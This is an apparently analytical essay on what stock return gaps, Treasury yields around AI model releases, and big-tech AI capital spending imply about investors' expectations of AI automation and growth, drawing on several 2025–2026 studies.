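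Shares that gain from AI earn more on average if AI makes the typical investor richer, and less if it makes the typical investor poorer. Wachter and Wachter assume that booms make investors richer, so their model produces a higher required return on these shares.

Older theories of technological displacement, as Borri and colleagues summarise them, differ in the same way. Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman predict lower average returns on shares that gain from new technology, because innovators do not share their gains with other households. Pastor and Veronesi's model allows for higher returns once so many companies have adopted a technology that its risk affects the whole economy. A positive gap in one two-year period is weak evidence for either view. Bond prices may be a better guide to whether investors expect to benefit from AI progress.

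### Repeated revision

Suppose instead that investors require no extra return for AI risk but repeatedly underestimate AI. Each time a new model surprises them, they raise their forecasts for companies that gain from AI and lower them for companies it threatens. The return gap would then consist of many small revaluations and, unlike a risk premium, would be evidence about changing expectations.

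Because prices already reflect what investors expect, well-informed investors should not revise their forecasts predictably in one direction. Surprises can still be mostly good or mostly bad for a time. If AI advanced faster between 2024 and 2026 than most investors had thought likely, most of the news in those years was good, and a researcher studying only those years would find a high average return that nobody could have predicted.

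The portfolio poses a problem for this explanation because investors could have built something close to it while the gap was opening. It uses only betas from earlier weeks, and OpenRouter shows total token counts on its public website. Ranking stocks by their response to token growth alone produces a gap of 49.4 basis points. If revised forecasts explain the whole gap, investors overlooked a profitable pattern for two years. That is possible with a new technology and an obscure data source, but less likely for the large companies that produce most of the gap, since many analysts follow them.

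The best evidence that investors changed their forecasts is the average return gap of 1.7% that opened over the five trading days after 29 releases of leading models by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Borri and colleagues found an average gap of only 1.0% after 36 releases by other companies, so investors reacted more to the developers most likely to surprise them.

The standard adjustments reduce the 1.7% gap to 0.9%, with a t-statistic of 1.80. The 29 releases are also not fully independent, because five of them came between November 12 and December 11, 2025, and some days count towards more than one release. When measured from five days before a release, the gap reaches about 3.5%, which suggests that roughly half of it opened before the model was out. Investors may have heard rumours, or developers may tend to release models when AI shares are already rising.

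Judging by the release dates, about a quarter of the weeks contain one of these releases. The average gap is 34.3 basis points without those weeks, so they must have had an average gap of about 140 basis points and contributed more than half of the overall gain. This concentration fits changed forecasts well, but it doesn't rule out payment for risk. Investors who hold a risky share through a release bear most of the risk in that week, so they may also earn most of their compensation then.

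The remaining 34.3 basis points are equally ambiguous. They amount to about 18% a year, which is still very large for a risk premium. They could instead come from good surprises in ordinary weeks, such as strong company earnings or chip orders. The gap's disappearance outside release weeks would have been strong evidence of changed forecasts, but its survival is much weaker evidence of payment for risk.

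### Chance and momentum

If the true average gap were zero, a t-statistic at least as far from zero as 2.85 would appear in about one sample in 200. But researchers can measure exposure to AI in many ways, and a measure that produces a large gap is more likely to attract attention. If twenty teams each tried a different measure and there were no true effect, the chance that at least one would find such a result is about 10%. Borri and colleagues repeatedly resampled blocks of consecutive weeks and found a 95% range of 24.1 to 96.6 basis points. This range excludes zero but is wide, with an upper end four times the lower.

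The AI betas are very uncertain because they are estimated from only 13 weeks of returns. For a stock whose weekly return typically varies by 8%, the beta has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, measured as the response to a one-standard-deviation change in the AI factor. On the same scale, the average beta is 2.9 points in the top group and minus 3.4 in the bottom group. Ranking thousands of stocks with no true exposure would produce groups almost as far apart. Many stocks are therefore probably in the top or bottom group by chance.

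Rankings that arise by chance do not create a gap on average, so this noise would normally make a true gap look smaller. Borri and colleagues tried to reduce the noise by moving each beta towards the average, correcting less reliable estimates more, and still found a gap of 46.2 basis points. Their betas do contain some information. When they estimated industry exposures over the full two years, three of the ten industries (health, non-durable goods and retail) had exposures clearly different from zero, which would rarely happen by chance alone.

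Adding momentum to the standard adjustments lowers the gap only from 54.5 to 52.6 basis points, even though the top group consisted of past winners. Individual stocks' AI betas also still predicted returns after the researchers controlled for each stock's earlier gains. But the usual momentum measure covers all kinds of stocks, so it could miss a wave of buying limited to companies that investors associated with AI.

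If chance or a wave of buying produced the gap, it should fade or reverse. Payment for risk should continue even when AI progresses exactly as investors expect, while gains from changed forecasts should stop once investors have learned what AI can do. Distinguishing these outcomes may take a long time, because if returns stay as volatile as they have been over the past two years, researchers would need about ten years of weekly returns to tell a true premium of 10 percentage points a year from zero.

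A mixture of explanations fits the results better than any single one. The gap is too large to be only a risk premium, and its concentration around releases suggests that good news contributed a lot. The results are weak when firms are weighted equally and when semiconductor controls are added, so luck could also explain much of the gap.

### Why the weekly gaps do not add up to a forecast

Adding up the weekly gaps and putting the total into the conversion formula gives an impossible result. Over 108 weeks, 60.4 basis points a week comes to about 65%. With the inputs of the benchmark for rapid automation, a gap that large would mean that AI eventually saves about 125% of exposed labour cost.

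The calculation fails even if changed forecasts caused the entire gap, because the formula needs two fixed groups of companies and the portfolio's groups keep changing. Two companies are enough to show the problem:

| | Company A | Company B | Weekly gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | In the top group, rises 1% | In the bottom group, unchanged | 1 point |
| Week 2 | In the bottom group, falls 1% | In the top group, unchanged | 1 point |
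| Change over both weeks | Almost none | None | 2 points |

The portfolio gains 2 points because it owns company A while A's price rises and shorts A while the price falls. At the end, both companies are worth almost the same as at the start. Repeating the two weeks 33 times would produce 66 points without any lasting change in what investors expect either company to earn.

The total can also miss a real revaluation. If a company gains 20% in weeks when its estimated beta puts it in one of the middle groups, the portfolio owns none of its shares, so the gain doesn't affect the total. To measure how far investors have revalued exposed companies, a researcher has to choose the groups once and keep them, as Eisfeldt and colleagues did on the day before ChatGPT's release.

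### Exposure to AI use and exposure of work

Even a fixed ranking by AI beta would show expected automation only if companies with high betas employed people whose work AI can do. Borri and colleagues tested this by calculating a market-based exposure for 649 occupations. They averaged the AI betas of the companies in each industry, then averaged those industry betas for each occupation, weighted by the share of its workers in each industry. If three quarters of an occupation's workers were in retail and a quarter in health care, its exposure would be three quarters of retail's beta plus a quarter of health care's.

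The resulting ranking is only weakly correlated with five existing scores of what AI can do. Each correlation is between -0.08 and 0.08, and all five scores together explain only 1.3% of the differences between occupations. The two scores from the ChatGPT study explain 0.1%. Occupations that rank higher on a widely used score of what GPT-4 can speed up have slightly higher market-based exposure, while those that rank higher on a score based on AI patents have slightly lower exposure.

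Market-based exposure is high for occupations that involve persuading and teaching people or installing and repairing equipment, and low for science and health care. It also falls as occupations involve more analytical work. This pattern is surprising, because analytical work should be near the top if investors were rewarding companies for savings on work that language models do well.

Borri and colleagues suggest that the occupations with the highest AI betas may be "weak links", tasks that limit output because AI improves them only slowly. If so, a high AI beta indicates work that AI cannot easily automate, which is almost the opposite of what a task score measures. But workers who are hard to replace could ask for higher pay, so it is unclear why the gains would go to their employers' shareholders.

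Part of the mismatch arises because averaging exposure by industry blurs the differences that task scores are meant to capture. An accountant and a nurse at the same hospital receive the same exposure, although AI can do much more of the accountant's work. The 60.4 basis points still can't be treated as a return to companies with automatable work, because the companies in the top group may have no more of it than those in the bottom group. The difference in exposed labour cost, e in the conversion formula, is unknown and could be zero or negative.

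A company's AI beta has little to do with familiar ideas of exposure. Among the largest American companies, the advertising software firm AppLovin has the highest average AI beta and the vaccine maker Moderna the lowest. The travel company Expedia is near the top, and AMD, which sells AI chips, is near the bottom. Investors were selling software shares for fear of AI in the last quarter of the data, yet those shares did better in weeks when AI use grew faster. A one-standard-deviation rise in the AI factor came with an extra return of almost 1%. If growing use of AI had frightened investors, the relationship should have been negative, though about 13 weeks of data is limited evidence.

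The researchers looked separately at requests in which a model used an external tool, a sign that it was working as an agent. Agents are closer than chatbots to automating whole jobs, so if expected automation drives the return gap, the gap should be large when stocks are ranked by their response to this kind of use. It was only 2.4 basis points a week, compared with 46.1 for all other use. But agents were rare until 2025, so the smaller figure has a standard error of about 40 basis points, and a true gap as large as 60 basis points is still possible.

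## What bond yields and AI investment add about the whole economy

A long-short portfolio cancels out any effect AI has on all companies equally, so its returns can't be used to measure that shared effect, which is known as the missing intercept. Bond prices and capital spending avoid this problem. A government bond makes fixed payments, so its price doesn't depend on which companies benefit from AI, and the largest technology companies now invest enough in AI to affect the whole economy. Both kinds of evidence are hard to interpret for other reasons.

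A bond's real yield is its yearly return after inflation if held until it matures. Expected growth should raise real yields, because people who expect to be richer have less reason to save. Expecting AI to kill everyone should also raise them, because it leaves people even less reason to save. In *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) noted that 30- to 50-year real yields were low, and concluded that investors either thought advanced AI was unlikely in that period or badly underestimated how soon it would come. But people who don't know whether AI will make them rich or poor may save more as a precaution, which would lower yields.

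### Yields around model releases

If investors take transformative AI seriously, news about AI progress should move long-term yields. The July 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper tests this on 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. It tracks US government bond yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after.

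Yields fell, by more than 10 basis points (0.10 percentage points) on average at some maturities. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside experts already had access to some of the models. Yields were still lower six weeks after the release. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too, so lower expected inflation cannot fully explain the fall.

Andrews and Farboodi judged whether each release was good news for AI progress using forecasts from Metaculus, a website whose members predict when the first general AI system will appear. The median forecast moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17. From 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after, the ten-year real yield tended to fall most when the forecast date moved earlier by the most, with a rank correlation of 0.61 between the two changes.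 Over the longer window the correlation was only 0.22, which could easily be due to chance.

The sample has only thirty releases, and many of their windows overlap because sixteen came in 2025. Andrews and Farboodi therefore used tests that remain valid in small samples. One replaces the release dates with random dates from the same years, 5,000 times, and counts how often the random dates produce an equally large change. Another keeps the release dates and shifts the yield data by up to 199 trading days, to allow for the possibility that one company's release prompts another's. This test must exclude releases after July 7, 2025. The table gives the probability of a result at least as extreme if releases had no connection with yields, corrected for testing many maturities.

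| Releases | Trading days on each side | Random dates | Shifted yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15 | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| All | 30 | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| Forecast moved earlier | 15 | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| Forecast moved earlier | 30 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| Forecast moved later | 15 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| Forecast moved later | 30 | 0.744 | 1.000 |

The evidence is good for the shorter window and weaker for the longer one. The result does not depend on any single release, not even GPT-4, which came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Leaving out certain sets of two or three releases makes the result statistically insignificant, though yields still fall.

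The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares mostly moved no more around these releases than around random dates, but this is only weak evidence that the common component was zero. With typical daily moves of 1%, an average over 30 windows of 60 trading days has a standard error of at least 1.4%, so a rise of 2% per release could have gone unnoticed.

### What the fall in yields might mean

The fall in yields is puzzling, since faster growth should raise them. In the September 2025 version of their paper, which covered only releases in 2023 and 2024, Andrews and Farboodi concluded that investors had mainly come to expect slower consumption growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome, meaning either human extinction or such abundance that investments no longer matter. The blog Marginal Revolution presented the paper that month and gave "No" as the answer to its title question, whether markets believe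 in transformative AI.

That summary was misleading even then, because the 2025 version also argued that investors take the possibility seriously. If they didn't, a new chatbot should not move government bond yields. The 2026 version makes that argument its main conclusion. It says that what the fall implies about growth depends on the economic model, and that the data cannot show which explanation is right.

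**Lower growth or fewer extreme outcomes.** In the paper's simplest model, a release lowers the real yield on loans starting ten years from now by about 0.098 percentage points. The model assumes that each point of expected growth adds two points to real yields, so the average release would have lowered expected growth by 0.049 points a year. Over 30 releases, that comes to about 1.5 points, most of the growth a rich country normally expects. Chow and colleagues found across countries that each point of expected growth adds only half a point to real yields. Using that figure, the total would be almost 6 points, which is not credible. It is also unclear why faster AI progress would make investors expect slower growth.

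The same fall in yields could mean that the yearly chance of an extreme outcome dropped by 0.098 percentage points per release, or 2.9 points in all. Investors would then have had to start with a yearly chance of at least 2.9%, unless other news raised it between releases. An extreme outcome would make ordinary and inflation-protected bonds equally worthless, so a change in its probability should not affect their relative price. But at long maturities, ordinary bonds rose in price relative to inflation-protected ones, so a lower chance of an extreme outcome cannot be the only explanation.

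Greater uncertainty about growth would also lower yields. But uncertainty about a growth rate compounds over time, so yields should fall most at the longest maturities, and Andrews and Farboodi found no such pattern.

In Caleb Maresca's model, interest rates fall because of how AI divides wealth. If the gains go to people who own risky assets, the people who set the price of safe bonds may expect lower wages and save more. Ricardo Caballero's model, which Andrews and Farboodi also discuss, has a similar result because AI enriches households that already save much of their income. Falling yields are therefore compatible with extensive automation. However, according to the summary that Marginal Revolution quotes, Maresca's model predicts only a small effect on yields, even when companies adopt AI quickly.

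### Growth and the government's finances

The explanations so far treat government bonds as safe, but Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth makes them safer. A government repays its debt out of future surpluses, which are the taxes it collects minus what it spends on everything except interest. Tax revenue grows slightly faster than the economy because higher incomes push people into higher tax brackets. Faster growth raises spending much less, because the cost of Medicare depends mainly on how many people turn 65, and most Social Security payments follow inflation once a person has retired.

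The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points lower each year for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion in mandatory spending. Kung and colleagues calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would raise the value of government debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4%, even if real interest rates rose along with growth. They put the resulting fall in yields at about 70 basis points in one passage and 101 in another.

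In the 17 releases cited from an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study, the ten-year yield fell by 9 basis points over fifteen days. If 0.1 points of growth corresponds to 70 basis points, each release raised expected growth by about 0.013 points, or 0.4 points over 30 releases. That total is much more believable than the 1.5-point decline above, and it has the opposite sign.

Some evidence goes against this reading. If investors thought the government had become less likely to default, insurance against default should have become cheaper around the releases. Andrews and Farboodi found that the price of five-year insurance changed little, although five-year yields fell. Lower inflation could help bondholders without changing the risk of default, but it would not explain why yields on inflation-protected bonds fell.

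The budget may also gain less from AI than from other kinds of growth. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, a Brookings working paper, lists five offsetting forces: longer lives, support for displaced workers, lower average tax rates as income shifts from labour to capital, higher interest rates and an AI arms race. According to Bove (2026), AI could reduce deficits by $2.2 trillion by 2036, but more than half of that saving could disappear. Two of the five forces come directly from automation, so the argument of Kung and colleagues is stronger for AI that makes workers more productive than for AI that replaces them. Congress could also use up the savings, for example by cutting taxes as it did in 2001 and 2003.

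### Open and closed models

Almost all of the models in these studies are closed, meaning the public cannot download them. Björkegren added open models, covering 24 closed releases and 23 open ones. Fifteen trading days after a closed release, 30-year yields were 13 to 18 basis points lower relative to their trend, but after an open release they were 11 to 15 basis points higher. Across all releases, the change was close to zero.

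The rise in yields after open releases is the less certain part of this result, and in some tests it is hard to distinguish from the trend. The difference between open and closed releases is clearer. Björkegren found that neither a model's performance, its distance from the best model available nor its country of origin explained the difference. Metaculus forecasts did not explain it either, which weakens the case that yields respond mainly to good news about progress. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open, yields still fell around good news, but the result was less significant.

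Since open and closed models use similar technology, investors may be reacting to who will profit from it. The developer of a closed model and its shareholders keep more of the gain, while an open model lets many businesses build their own products, and they may borrow to do so. This would fit the economic models of Maresca and Caballero, in which yields fall when the gains go to people who save a lot. Björkegren also allows that investors may expect open models to bring faster growth or more danger. Under each explanation, a change in yields after a release reflects more than how much work investors expect AI to automate.

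### What capital spending implies

Wachter and Wachter infer expectations from spending instead of asset prices. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and expected to invest about $755 billion in 2026. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the five will invest $1,090 billion in 2027, or 3.4% of American GDP. Companies that invest this much will lose a great deal of money unless their AI business grows to match, so the spending shows how much growth their managers expect.

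Their model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. When productivity in the AI sector jumps, companies there want more data centres and chips in the same proportion. If a quarter of this equipment wears out each year, the $155 billion of 2022 was just enough to maintain a stock worth $620 billion. Let B be the factor by which productivity rises. Between 2024 and 2027 the companies have to replace a quarter of the old stock, expand it to B times its size, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of three years:

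total investment = 620 × [0.25 + (B − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × B]

Actual and expected investment over the four years adds up to $2,452 billion, which gives a B of about 2.7. At that value, the companies spend $155 billion on the first replacement, $1,047 billion on expansion and $1,250 billion on later replacements.

The AI sector produced about 3% of output before the boom, so multiplying its productivity by 2.7 adds just over 5% to GDP by 2030. Wachter and Wachter then allow for two more booms of the same size, one in 2029 and one in 2030, each with a 50% probability.

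| Further booms | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI sector's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

The average of the three outcomes is about 26% of GDP, but most of that comes from the 50% probabilities, which Wachter and Wachter chose to represent the greatest possible uncertainty. Only the 5% follows from the investment figures. That 5% is still well above most other estimates. The German development bank KfW (2026) reports that the CBO expects AI to add 0.1 percentage points a year to growth, while the Dallas Fed and Goldman Sachs each estimated 0.3 points. Over seven years, these would add up to about 0.7% and 2%.

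Wachter and Wachter use stock prices to forecast growth after 2030. In May 2026 the dividends of S&P 500 companies were about 1% of their share prices. With a real required return of about 8%, the Gordon growth model implies that dividends will grow by about 7% a year. A boom every 25 years on average would produce that growth in the AI sector. The 8% includes an assumed risk premium of 5%, and a premium of 3% would lower the implied growth to less than 5%. This forecast is therefore much less certain than the forecast of a 2.7-fold boom.

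Managers may be wrong, as they were when telecommunications companies laid too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. They could also overinvest without misjudging the technology. If five companies each expect to win most of the same market, their total spending will be more than the market can repay. Wachter and Wachter address this by calculating B separately for each company, as if it expected to be the only survivor. The result ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so a high estimate does not depend on adding the companies together. But this does not answer the objection, because at most one of the five can be the only survivor. The spending is good evidence that managers expect a large AI business, but weaker evidence that the economy will support one.

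AI investment also measures expected sales of AI rather than expected labour savings. Spending on data centres could be the same whether customers buy AI to replace staff, make staff more productive or offer new products.

### Combining the three kinds of evidence

Bond yields could help distinguish between small and large AI savings that produce the same return gap. At the benchmark's speed, the two hypothetical companies from the conversion formula gain about 9% and 4%, a gap of 5 points. The gap is the same whether AI saves 10% of exposed labour cost and shareholders keep all the savings, or AI saves 80% and shareholders keep an eighth.

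On average, the two companies save 3.25% of their labour cost in the first case and 26% in the second. Labour receives about 53% of American output. If all companies were like these two, and the people whose time AI saved did equally valuable work elsewhere, output would eventually rise by about 2% in the first case and 14% in the second. Growth over the first ten years would be about 0.15 and 1.1 points a year higher, respectively. Using Chow and colleagues' response of half a point of yield per point of growth, the ten-year real yield would rise by less than 0.1 points in the first case and almost 0.6 in the second.

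Raising the discount rate by 0.6 percentage points for ten years also lowers the companies' value by about 4.5%, so the average gain in the second case falls from almost 7% to 2%. The table also shows a case where shareholders keep half of a large saving, and one where growth rises permanently from 2% to 7%.

| Expected automation | Return gap | Whole market | Ten-year real yield |
|---|---|---|---|
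| Limited: 10% of exposed labour cost, shareholders keep all | 5 points | Up 6% | Up less than 0.1 points |
| Extensive: 80%, shareholders keep an eighth | 5 points | Up 2% | Up almost 0.6 points |
| Extensive: 80%, shareholders keep half | 21 points | Up 21% | Up almost 0.6 points |
| Transformative: growth of 7% a year | Possibly small, if AI can do most work everywhere | From a small fall to a doubling | Up 2.5 points |

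The market's response in the bottom row depends on risk. The $80 share from the Gordon growth example would double in price if its growth rate rose by 5 points and its required return by 2.5. If investors also wanted the extra 3 points of return that Wachter and Wachter's model predicts, its price would instead fall by 9%. The table leaves out extra sales to customers who have become richer, which would raise the market's value in the extensive cases.

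The yield column is the least reliable because it assumes the usual relationship between growth and interest rates. In Wachter and Wachter's model, even an economy dominated by AI has a safe rate only about half a percentage point higher, since uncertainty makes people want safe assets. Two of Maresca's models give opposite results. Interest rates fall in the one that Marginal Revolution quotes, but in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), one-year rates could reach 10% to 16% before transformative AI arrives, because households compete for the wealth that will give them control of AI labour.

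Actual real yields were high by late 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026) gives that figure for December 2, with the ordinary ten-year yield at 5.07%. The S&P 500 stood at about 7,345 on November 30, some 80% above its level on the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. The market and bond yields therefore look most like the row in which AI saves a lot of labour and shareholders keep half of the gain. The return gap does not match that row, since companies with exposed workforces gained only about 5% after ChatGPT's release and investors sold many labour-heavy companies in early 2026. The large weekly gap between stocks with high and low AI betas does not make up for this mismatch, because those betas hardly reflect how much of a company's work AI can do.

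One way to reconcile the three is that investors expect AI suppliers, rather than the companies that save labour, to keep most of the profit. Chipmakers' share prices and the capital spending both fit this explanation. If so, investors expect heavy use of AI, which probably includes a good deal of automation, though it is unclear how much.

But yields may be high for reasons mostly unrelated to growth. The housing economist Tom Lawler attributes most of the 2026 rise to higher expected short-term rates, with little change in expected inflation, according to EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026). Faster growth could explain the higher expected rates, but so could a central bank fighting inflation. On the day of the S&P 500 figure above, *Bond Buyers Are Pulling the 10-Year Treasury Yield Lower* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reported that the Federal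 Reserve was preparing to raise rates.

AI companies' own borrowing may also be pushing yields up. In May, 30-year yields reached their highest level since 2007, and analysts quoted in Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) partly blamed investment in AI infrastructure. The Dallas Fed (2026) estimated that AI borrowing could add up to an eighth as much long-term debt to the market that year as the Treasury would. In *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026), MSCI doubts that the effect is large, because investors increasingly treat AI companies' bonds as riskier than government debt. Heavy borrowing also shows that companies expect AI to be profitable, so it is not entirely separate from expected growth.

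A real yield of 2.91% counts against investors being confident of transformative AI within a few years, unless interest rates behave as they do in Maresca's later model. Investors could still see a substantial probability of it, because a one-in-ten chance of the growth in the table's bottom row would add only about a quarter of a percentage point to the ten-year real yield. In November 2026 that yield rose by more than this in ten days, from 2.63% to 2.92%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026).
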